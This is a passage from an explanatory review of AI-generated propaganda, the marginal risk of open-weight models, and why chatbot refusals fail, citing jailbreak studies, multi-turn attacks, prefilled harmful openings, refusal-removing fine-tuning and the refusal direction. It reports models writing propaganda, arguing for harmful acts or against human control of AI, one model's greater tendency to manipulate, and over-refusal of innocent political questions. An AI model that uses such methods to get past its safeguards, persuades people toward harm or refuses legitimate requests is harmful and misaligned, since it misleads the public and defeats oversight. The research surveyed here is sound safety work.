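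Skill and habit are the more serious obstacles. Musser points out that Russian operators rarely used faked video and images for years after the technology appeared, and suspects that ease of use influences propagandists more than capability does. In 2023, some Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read the output first. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators whom OpenAI caught in 2026 relied on a hosted service even though capable open-weight models were free to download. Olejnik had reasoned that covert operators could not depend on such a service because it might expose them. Other operators have switched to open-weight models, including CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that runs altered versions itself.

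## The view that text is not what influence operations lack

Whether a propagandist uses ChatGPT or an altered open-weight model matters only if the resulting text has some effect. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) doubt that it has much. They argue that false content was already plentiful and cheap to produce before chatbots, and that its producers lack an audience. Some sceptics also defend the open release of model weights, but for different reasons, and a reader can accept either argument without the other.

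### Supply, demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier discuss three fears about generative AI: that it will produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader.

False stories are easy to find and rarely behind a paywall, so people who want them don't need a larger supply. The average internet user still reads very few, and a small, vocal group reads most of them. Members of this group have no special access to false stories, but look for them because they tend to distrust institutions or be strongly partisan. Similarly, conspiracy theories are available online worldwide but are more popular in more corrupt countries. Because people's attention is limited, new false articles mostly compete with old ones.

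On quality, the essay points out that propagandists have long had Photoshop and often don't bother with it, perhaps because a rough image can seem more authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved material. AI can also help journalists. Simon, Altay and Mercier write that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. This range reflects how rare misinformation is. If it makes up a share s of what people read, a 1% rise in reliable reading adds as many views as a rise in misinformation of

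$$\frac{1-s}{s}\ \text{percent}$$

This comes to 19% if s is 5%, and 99% if s is 1%.

The comparison makes sense for the news a country reads overall, but less so for influence operations. Getting people to read more reliable news does not help Li Ying, the dissident whom Chinese operators wanted to harass. An operation can also work without false stories. Operators posing as Americans linked to genuine news about electricity prices, and they needed readers to believe the accounts were real.

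The third fear is that a model can target every voter with a different message. Someone still has to pay to put each message in front of the right person, and studies of personalised political advertising find small effects at best. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) also reports that across 40 field experiments, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the advertisements barely affected them.

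These results make it unlikely that a few thousand covert comments will decide a national election. They are less informative about a campaign against a little-known person or on a subject that few people write about, and Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate. Both essays also rely mainly on evidence from democracies, and the 2023 essay relies mainly on evidence from wealthy countries with competitive media.

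Some practitioners share the sceptics' view. In the Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, a platform safety worker with years of experience in election protection argues that producing content is not the key problem and that the ways of distributing it have changed little.

### What does an open-weight model add?

The sceptics' argument is about AI in general, but decisions about releasing weights need a narrower comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what hosted models or older technologies already make possible. Some of its 25 authors have an interest in the answer because they work for Meta, GitHub or Hugging Face, which publish or host such models.

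Their framework has six steps. For disinformation, they applied it to Musser's study of what language models save a propagandist.

| Step | What an analyst should establish | How Musser's study did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: propagandists producing cheap content |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm there is without open-weight models | Partial: examples of Russian and Chinese mass posting, but not their effect on society |
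| 3. Existing defences | What already limits that harm, and how well | Missing: mentions defences without assessing them |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open-weight models add to the harm | Missing: shows that writing gets cheaper, but not that the content works or gets past defences |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new or better defences could deal with the addition | Partial: covers monitoring of hosted models, but not what social media platforms could do |
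| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | Clear: states assumptions about operators and costs |

The second and third steps describe the world without open-weight models, and the fourth compares it with the world that has them. Kapoor and colleagues think Musser's analysis is incomplete because it covers only the cost of writing. Operators also have to maintain accounts and keep platforms from removing them, which probably costs more. If writing takes up a tenth of an operation's budget, for example, even a free and flawless model cuts the total by only a tenth. But Kapoor and colleagues give no figure for these distribution costs either, so their objection is plausible but unmeasured.

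They examined seven misuse studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found gaps in six. They say a gap does not make a study wrong, only insufficient to prove that open-weight models add to the risk. For disinformation, their assessment supports only that conclusion, not a finding that the risk is low. Where they had evidence, they rated the marginal risk itself. In February 2024 they rated it as low for automated searches for software flaws. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight models had made those images much easier to produce and had already led to documented harm.

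The answer also depends on what a downloaded model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safer just because it is hosted, since its safeguards fail too. In StratCom's test, the model without refusals scored only somewhat higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on misinformation, which suggests a small marginal risk if we consider only what the models will write. But the provider of a hosted model can also investigate accounts, and an operator who switches to a downloaded model avoids that. A full analysis would include this loss of oversight, which StratCom's scores don't measure.

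As its authors acknowledge, the framework cannot anticipate risks that nobody has thought of and does not weigh the harm of releasing a model against the benefits.

### The 78 election deepfakes

Two of the authors, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, later checked the sceptical view against the elections of 2024. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of known AI use in that year's elections around the world. They asked whether each one was meant to deceive, and what similar content would have cost without AI.

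In 39 of the 78 cases they found no deceptive intent. These included parodies, wrong answers from chatbots, and a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a copy of his own voice. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve their material in 19 of them. The other 39 cases were deceptive. Four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

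Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make with actors, video editors or Photoshop experts. In the best-known case, a phone message used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, though the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and one dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

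Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts of "cheap fakes", which people make by ordinary means such as slowing down a video or cutting a word out of a speech. Cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election, and more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh. The two argue that this is because misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and do not need high quality to be convinced. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, and sees sharing as a form of social signalling.

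The review is good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about covert text. A database of known cases favours videos and recordings that caught someone's attention, and a fake commenter who passes as human would not appear in it. The cost estimates are also for single items. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one video, but Musser estimates that ten million human-written posts cost about $4.4 million, and at that scale AI saves a substantial amount.

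*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the explanation and faults both groups of sceptics by name for treating quality, cost and distribution as the main limits on deepfakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious or promotional because deception could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. If so, the results may not apply to influence operations, whose members hide their identities and have less reason to worry about their reputations.

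The harm can take forms other than false belief. A researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had apparently had some success in stirring up partisan hostility. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) documents proven and potential harms using 112 fact checks of AI content by the charity Full Fact from 2025 and 2026. Because the researchers selected only AI content, their collection cannot show how much AI adds to the total, but it gives sceptics newer cases to answer than those from 2024.

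### After persuasive chatbots and cheap agents

The 2023 essay considered whether chatbots might pose as people on social media, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation. It called the idea "entirely speculative" and did not pursue it. That was reasonable at the time, but two years later Anthropic caught a firm using Claude to run political personas for clients. Research on AI persuasion now centres on conversation, and software agents can run many accounts with little human help.

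Simon and Altay dealt with part of this in July 2025. They accepted that conversations with language models can change people's opinions on subjects such as vaccines and climate policy, but gave several reasons to doubt that this would transform politics:

- The participants in those experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, and people may not do so otherwise.
- Models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages.
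- Reaching people costs more than with ordinary campaign methods.
- Early evidence suggested that models persuade by giving accurate facts, which would favour the truth.

Later evidence has weakened the last reason most. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can argue effectively for falsehoods too. The point about cost has held up only in part. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two survey experiments that put the cost of persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though the traditional methods were still easier to scale up.

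On AI companions, Simon and Altay argue that even spouses seldom change each other's political views, and that users remain aware that a chatbot is artificial. The second argument does not apply to influence operations, because a fake persona works only if people believe it is a real person. Simon and Altay also doubt that AI companies would let outsiders target voters through the companies' own chatbots. They may be right, but an operator who runs an open-weight model and posts from fake accounts does not need an AI company's permission.

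AI agents pose a different problem for the demand-side argument. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) reports that researchers who warn of coordinated AI personas worry less about false stories than about "synthetic consensus", a manufactured impression that everyone agrees. A campaign to create that impression would not depend on people wanting misinformation, although they would still need to notice it.

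Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on past elections, but not subtler ones, and they call for more research. They also accept that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. In a conversation recorded in January 2026 for the podcast *Future Knowledge*, Kapoor repeated his general position that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology shaped by institutions and incentives. That position is about AI as a whole and does not settle what cheap agents will do for propagandists.

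### The separate case for open weights

The argument for releasing weights does not depend on any of this. Someone could think that AI propaganda is harmless and still oppose release because of fake sexual images or weapons. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers who showed how easily a model's refusals can be removed, considers open-weight models essential to research. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the benefits of open weights separately from the risks, and qualify most of the benefits.

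Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and they need a fixed copy to repeat an experiment, which they cannot do once a company retires a hosted model. Safeguards can also interfere with research. One team simulated the behaviour of online communities, including their toxic speech, and used models without safety filters because most hosted models would have suppressed the results. Other researchers used open-weight models to discover jailbreaks that also worked on hosted chatbots, which gave the providers a chance to fix them. But some research also needs the training data, which most releases leave out.

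Journalists and auditors can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission. Such testing matters most for groups that developers tend to overlook. But they cannot learn anything from the weights about working conditions at the developer or how people use the model after release.

Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A small firm that cannot afford this can compete by adapting a released model, for example to a language that the large companies serve badly. A greater variety of models also makes one fault less likely to affect many services at once. But open weights do little to reduce concentration in the chip market, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly measured the economic benefits.

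A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. An opposition group in a repressive country could protect its drafts in the same way. A propagandist can also keep status reports away from OpenAI's investigators this way, and the model's developer cannot restrict this privacy to particular users.

**Political speech.** The provider of a hosted chatbot alone decides what the model may say, and its decisions affect more people as chatbots become a common source of information. OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules on campaign content, and Anthropic has relaxed its own since 2024. A small party that builds its campaign on one of these services has no say when the rules change. An open-weight model also starts with its developer's choices, but the party can alter them or keep using an old version. Kapoor and colleagues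 value this because it lets more people decide what a model should refuse. They think that decision should take account of everyone with a stake in it.

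## Whether refusals hold against someone who wants propaganda

Mainstream models answer many of the requests a propagandist would make, and their refusals fail for reasons that lie in how the models are trained. Researchers have tested this since 2023 by sending models thousands of harmful or political requests, with and without jailbreaks. Yet both sides of the debate over hosted safeguards assume that these models will often refuse a propagandist. Defenders count on refusals to slow operators down, and critics reply that operators can switch to a model that never refuses.

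### Two gaps in refusal training

A prominent explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They trace jailbreaks to what they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals seldom conflict in everyday use, but a jailbreak words a request so that refusing would mean ignoring an apparently harmless instruction or breaking off a text at an unlikely point. Since refusal is only a learned tendency, enough pressure to answer can outweigh it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who say that a request is for education or research. The marketing frame that Tian and Rizoiu used at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) probably worked the same way. The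 model that had refused them then presented a Labor policy on retirement savings as a "quasi inheritance tax", with hashtags, image ideas and separate posts for each platform.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more than refusal training. A model learns from pre-training to handle rare languages, codes and odd formats, but its refusal examples are mostly plain requests in common languages. It may therefore answer a request in an unusual form that it would refuse in a plain one. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a test of disinformation requests in English, Spanish and Hindi, contains a likely example. Language made little difference to most results, but the best-defended model, a small version of Meta's Llama, complied much more often in Hindi than in English or Spanish when the researchers asked for a news article instead of a tweet.

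Most types of jailbreak exploit one of these gaps. Role-play and invented purposes rely on competing objectives, while disguised or fragmented requests rely on mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines this scheme but cautions that researchers still do not fully understand why particular jailbreaks work.

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to design new jailbreaks for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and another 317 that they did not look at until they had finished designing the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks worked on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the safety tests, which the companies had already used to improve the models. When the researchers altered only the part of a jailbreak that was supposed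 to create the conflict, GPT-4 went back to refusing, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The success rate is weaker evidence that the answers were useful, because the researchers counted any answer on the topic and did not grade its quality.

The three models are long out of date, and developers have since trained against the jailbreaks in the paper. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still relies on the same two explanations, and reports that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem, because larger models would still have conflicting goals and might gain abilities that the refusal examples don't cover. They concluded that a safeguard has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a simple filter cannot catch a request that only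 the model can decipher.

### Refusals that rest on the opening words

Refusals are also weak because they depend heavily on how the reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (word fragments) of a reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a chat version of Llama 2, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base version of the same model, which has had no refusal training, and made its replies start with an apology and a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Web text rarely continues a refusal with the thing refused, so the base model could already continue a refusal safely, and refusal training only had to make it start with one.

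To see whether developers' training had gone any further than that, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models at every position in a harmful answer. Their measure was

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here x is the request, y<sub>&lt;k</sub> is the harmful answer up to position k, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. D<sub>k</sub> is zero where the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from almost zero to more than half as the opening got longer.

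This is unsurprising given the training formula. Each term raises the probability of the next word given the words before it, which in a refusal example are already part of a refusal. People do not naturally write examples in which an assistant begins to help with a crime and then stops. Reinforcement learning does not supply them either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

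Developers can fix much of this. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and the resulting model better resisted several common exploits. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests introducing the training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, this method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard training method.

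Tian and Rizoiu attribute shallow refusals to a model not being truly aware of what is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates that explanation. It inserted the markers that normally open a chatbot's turn into the middle of replies and found that the model's internal activity at those points separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the replies grew longer. The models evidently had information about harm that their ordinary training did not connect to what they wrote next. The paper bases a defence on this internal activity.

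A chatbot can also fail after opening with a refusal. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026) describes a reply in which ChatGPT declined to help suppress political dissidents, then outlined how a government could use cameras, phone records and social media to identify protest organisers. OpenAI now rewards safe partial answers over flat refusals, and this reply may be a partial answer in which the model misjudged which part was safe, though the paper does not establish the cause.

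Deeper refusals would help against requests that developers have labelled as harmful, but would do nothing about a request for a partisan comment that isn't in the refusal examples.

### What changes over a long conversation

An operator can also approach a request gradually, or try again after a refusal. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested how well this works for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models, then had another model hold 499 conversations, typically of five to ten turns, adapting its approach to the replies. On average, single prompts succeeded 13% of the time and conversations 64%. The success rate for conversations ranged from 26% for Google's Gemma-3-1B to 93% for Mistral Large-2.

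Cisco attributes the difference to models failing to keep up their defences over a long exchange. That may be partly right, but some increase would occur even if conversation did not wear a model down at all. If each turn were an independent attempt with a success rate p, the chance of at least one success in n turns would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p at 13% and n at seven, the formula gives 63%, almost exactly the average that Cisco found. Real turns are not independent, though, and the formula fits individual models less well. It predicts 61% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which complied in 86% of conversations, so gradual pressure probably does weaken that model. It predicts 37% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, close to the 40% observed, and 69% for Gemma-3-1B, which complied in only 26%. The explanation hardly matters to an operator, since anyone can send seven messages, but a developer needs to know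 it because training a model to remember the start of a conversation will not help if the problem is repeated attempts.

The tests cover many kinds of harm, from malicious code to leaks of private data, so the average success rates don't measure propaganda specifically. Chang and colleagues do list misinformation and manipulation among the categories with consistently high success rates. The single prompts and the conversations also covered different topics, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by 2025 standards, both conducted the conversations and judged whether they had succeeded. Cisco warns of false positives and false negatives.

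### Why political text is harder to police than weapons

A user might ask a chatbot for a paragraph accusing a mayor of selling the city's water to foreign investors. A rival candidate could print it in a leaflet, a comedian could read it out as satire, and an influence operation could post the same words from fifty fake accounts. Refusing to explain nerve agents inconveniences almost no one, but refusing to write this paragraph would mostly turn away people with a right to publish it.

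Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) designed *SocialHarmBench* to cover political harm because earlier safety tests concentrate on crimes such as fraud, terrorism and hacking. To keep the results clear, they left out requests that could plausibly be either benign or malicious. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes most of what influence operators ask for.

Refusing more political requests can also mean refusing harmless questions, a problem Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on tweets that governments or the platform had removed and half adapted from questions that are sensitive in China. Seven models refused between 20% and 63% of the prompts outright. The researchers then asked the models only whether they could answer questions about the same topics.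 DeepSeek's model still refused 12% of the time, GPT-4o 7% and Llama 3.3 1%. Yadav and colleagues count these refusals as censorship because the question contains no harmful request. Some may instead be caution about a topic whose name sounds harmful, but a user with an innocent question is refused either way.

Developers have also tried plain rules against voting recommendations, which are much easier to define than propaganda. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users asked. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (November 2026) used chatbots as voting advisers and found that they still usually named a party or candidate when pressed.

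### Openly harmful requests

*SocialHarmBench* contains 585 prompts in seven categories, with references to 34 countries. Its requests are explicit. One propaganda prompt, for example, asks for a national poster campaign that equates political dissent with treason. Pandey and colleagues sent the prompts to eight models without any jailbreak, and a separate AI grader decided whether each answer did what the prompt asked.

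| Model | Propaganda | Political manipulation | War crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 49% | 30% |

All eight models complied more often with requests for propaganda than with requests about war crimes, which fits the idea that developers concentrate on harms that are easy to define. Two hosted models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied with propaganda requests slightly more often than Qwen, an open-weight model. There were only 74 propaganda prompts, so small differences mean little, and Claude's 5% compliance rate represents just four answers. The paper's abstract gives a rate of 97 to 98% for Mistral 7B, but rates above 90% came from attacks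 that altered the models' weights. Mistral 7B complied with 59% of plain propaganda requests.

Refusals stop most requests that openly ask for propaganda, but an operator has no reason to state that purpose. Seven of the eight models refused or failed to fulfill at least two thirds of the open requests.

### Partisan posts

Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Will They Go?*, tested a task closer to the daily work of an influence operation. They wrote 90 political statements ranging from the extreme left to the extreme right, nine on each of ten subjects such as immigration, abortion and taxation. They asked 31 open-weight models to turn each statement into an engaging social media post of up to 280 characters, ten times over, which produced 900 posts per model for each way of asking.

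A separate model graded how faithfully a post expressed the statement, from 0 to 9, and gave 0 to refusals and to posts that missed the subject. The overall score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{OW}=\frac{1}{T\,P\,N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{p=0}^{P-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{t,p,i}}{9}$$

In this formula, s is the grade, T is the number of subjects (10), P is the number of positions on each subject (9) and N is the number of repetitions (10). OW stands for Overton window, a political science term for the range of opinions people consider acceptable to voice. A model that scores 1 would express all 90 opinions perfectly every time.

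Without any jailbreak, the 31 models averaged 0.853, and 23 of them scored above 0.85. The lowest score, 0.25, was for Gemma-3-1B, a small model that was also the most resistant in Cisco's conversations. Larger models often complied less than smaller ones in the same family. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, a model with two billion weights scored 0.93 and one with 27 billion scored 0.62.

The researchers then tried seven plain-language jailbreaks that anyone could write. The best raised the average to 0.936, and two others raised it by less. The remaining four lowered it by 0.03 to 0.09. These included appealing to authority, pleading, and getting a model to agree to something small before asking for more. The last of these lowered one Qwen3.5 model's score by 0.38. Such tactics may resemble the jailbreaks that developers use in refusal training, so they could make an ordinary request look suspicious.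 Yadav and colleagues saw a similar effect when they wrapped their prompts in a manipulative hypothetical scenario. Refusals rose in four of seven models, including from 37% to 63% in GPT-4o.

Combining techniques did not always work better than using a single one, either. Ruiz and colleagues built the best combination they could find for one small model and one larger one, then tried each on four other models of similar size. The small model's combination beat the best single technique on one of the four. The larger model's combination beat it on two, by about two percentage points at most. An operator who wants the last few points of compliance would have to experiment with each model separately, which takes time, but they would start from an average of 0.853 and have little left to gain.

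Refusals varied across the political spectrum. In 29 of the 31 models, posts were more faithful to left-wing statements than to right-wing ones, most clearly on immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. An operation like the Internet Research Agency's, which organised two opposing rallies in Houston, would have got more help promoting one rally than the other.

The scores have several limitations. Human raters agreed only moderately about the posts, though the grading model matched their consensus well. A model could get a 0 because it couldn't do the task as easily as because it refused, which matters most for very small models. Ruiz and colleagues tested no hosted chatbots and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some models do before answering. The requests also didn't mention fake accounts or deception. They asked for political opinions, which many people would think a model should write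 when asked.

### Messages for a chosen audience

Influence operators often want text for a particular group of readers, and models refused such requests less often than untargeted ones in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked six models for news articles supporting six false claims, including that the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. Some requests named no audience, some named one of seven groups, such as students or European conservatives, and some also described the group in detail. Refusals to requests with no audience made up 5.2% of the 2,268 articles, compared with 4.5% for requests that named a group and 3.5% for detailed requests. The detailed requests therefore drew about a third fewer refusals than those with no audience.

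Competing objectives could explain this, because each extra instruction gives the model another harmless-looking task. Zugecova and colleagues caution that the cause may be something else, such as the length of the prompt. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), a later study with 150 invented reader profiles, also found fewer refusals in all four languages it tested.

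Refusal rates depended far more on the model than on the audience. Google's Gemma 2 refused about two thirds of the requests, while GPT-4o, Mistral and Vicuna refused 1% or fewer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the spread was similar in StratCom's misinformation test a year later.

### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

In all of these tests, the model's task is to write a text, but an operator may also want a model that argues with people directly. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. A second model played the person, so the researchers did not have to expose anyone to arguments for terrorism.

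The test has 600 statements in six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial political or social claims, conspiracy theories, calls to undermine human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as mass murder or human trafficking. A simulated person starts with little belief in a statement, between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, and explains why. The model being tested is told to change that person's mind. After each of three rounds, a third model classifies whether the latest message was an attempt at persuasion, and a fourth checks for refusals.

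Every model tried to persuade on the harmless statements, and most also did so on controversial claims and conspiracy theories. The only exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which refused some of both, and a small Llama, which refused some of the conspiracy theories. On the plainly harmful acts, GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 of 100 cases, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in around 30.

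Kowal and colleagues then asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 acts, and it refused every time. It would not help a user plan an attack, but more often than not it would try to persuade someone else to carry one out. Mismatched generalisation fits this result well, since refusal examples probably include many requests for help with a crime but few instructions to recommend one to a stranger.

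The judging is reasonably reliable. Three human raters agreed with the judge model on 84% of a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. Across five judges and two models playing the person, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful acts stayed between 56% and 74%.

The share of persuasive messages fell over ten rounds of conversation, as models tended to wander off the subject or start agreeing with the person. Cisco found the reverse, but its attacker was trying to overcome refusals, whereas here nobody was steering the model back to its task. If an operator leaves a persona to argue by itself for weeks, it may drift from its task without ever refusing.

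FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped arguing for plainly harmful acts. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion in about 90% of cases involving such acts, including child sexual abuse and torture, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

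The researchers had not jailbroken Gemini in the usual sense, but in their standard instructions they tell a model that it is taking part in a research study and should argue as if its life depended on it. When they removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time. Changing how much the model reasons before answering had a larger effect, and on the high setting the attempt rate fell to about 25%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed close to zero on any setting, so extra reasoning does not explain why they were safer. In its own safety report, Google also recorded that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models.

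Gemini's rate rose and fell over a year of releases with no clear trend, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a company can bring these attempts close to zero by training and testing for them, but that progress in one version carries over to the next only if the company keeps doing so.

Refusals on milder topics matter more for influence operations. Incitement to murder is useful to terrorist recruiters, but a state that wants to spread a rumour about a foreign election has more use for persuasive arguments for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI. That is an improvement on earlier models, which refused almost none, but the two best-behaved models in the test still argued for most conspiracy theories on request.

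### How often an operator needs a jailbreak

Nobody has published a representative sample of what influence operators ask models for, so no single percentage can describe how often refusals hold, but the tests do show what that depends on.

An operator who wants partisan posts will rarely need a jailbreak. Most of the open-weight models that Ruiz and colleagues tested expressed nearly the whole political range, including the extremes, and Olejnik's small models never refused. The hosted models in the Attempt to Persuade Eval argued for most controversial claims when told to. Requests for translation or editing are even more innocuous.

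Jailbreaks become useful when a request reveals its purpose or attacks a named person, and when the operator insists on a well-defended model. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with four of 74 explicit propaganda requests, so an operator who wanted to use it would have to disguise the rest. Mistral 7B complied with 44 of the same requests without any rewording. Rewording a request is often enough to avoid a refusal, because the writer chooses how much of the campaign to reveal.

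There is little evidence on the newest models. Developers have replaced most of the systems in these tests, and the February results for GPT and Claude show that refusals can improve quickly when a company works on them. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, the most recent misuse test, ChatGPT complied with eight of 18 requests (44%) for help with disinformation and censorship, a lower rate than for any other category in the study. Some of these requests were plain and others used jailbreaks, but the sample is too small to show whether the jailbreaks made a difference. In one failed attempt, the model played the propaganda machine that the jailbreak told it to be, but said in that role that its civic integrity filters had rejected the order.

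## Whether safeguards can survive the release of a model's weights

No published method reliably preserves a model's refusals once someone who wants to remove them has the weights. A jailbreak has to work every time an operator uses it, but someone has to alter the weights only once, and anyone who copies the altered file gets a model that complies with plain requests. Further training can overwrite refusals, sometimes by accident, and a small edit can erase the internal pattern on which they largely depend. Developers have tried to prevent this by training models to withstand tampering and by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving material out works fairly well for knowledge about biological weapons, but it probably cannot work for persuasion.

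### How further training overwrites refusals

Fine-tuning on new examples changes the same weights that refusal training adjusted, and can make the model less likely to refuse. This often takes little training, probably because refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply.

Training a model to refuse a request leaves the underlying abilities in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" around abilities the model already had. A chatbot that refuses to write a smear has already learned from pre-training how smears read, and more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper without teaching it anything new.

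Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends to remove them. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters. The training rewards good letters and includes nothing to preserve the model's refusals, so they may weaken as the weights change. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmless data gave more harmful answers afterwards, with very little loss of ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text rapidly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

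### The refusal direction

A language model converts a request into long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found that refusals in each model largely depended on one direction, now known as the refusal direction.

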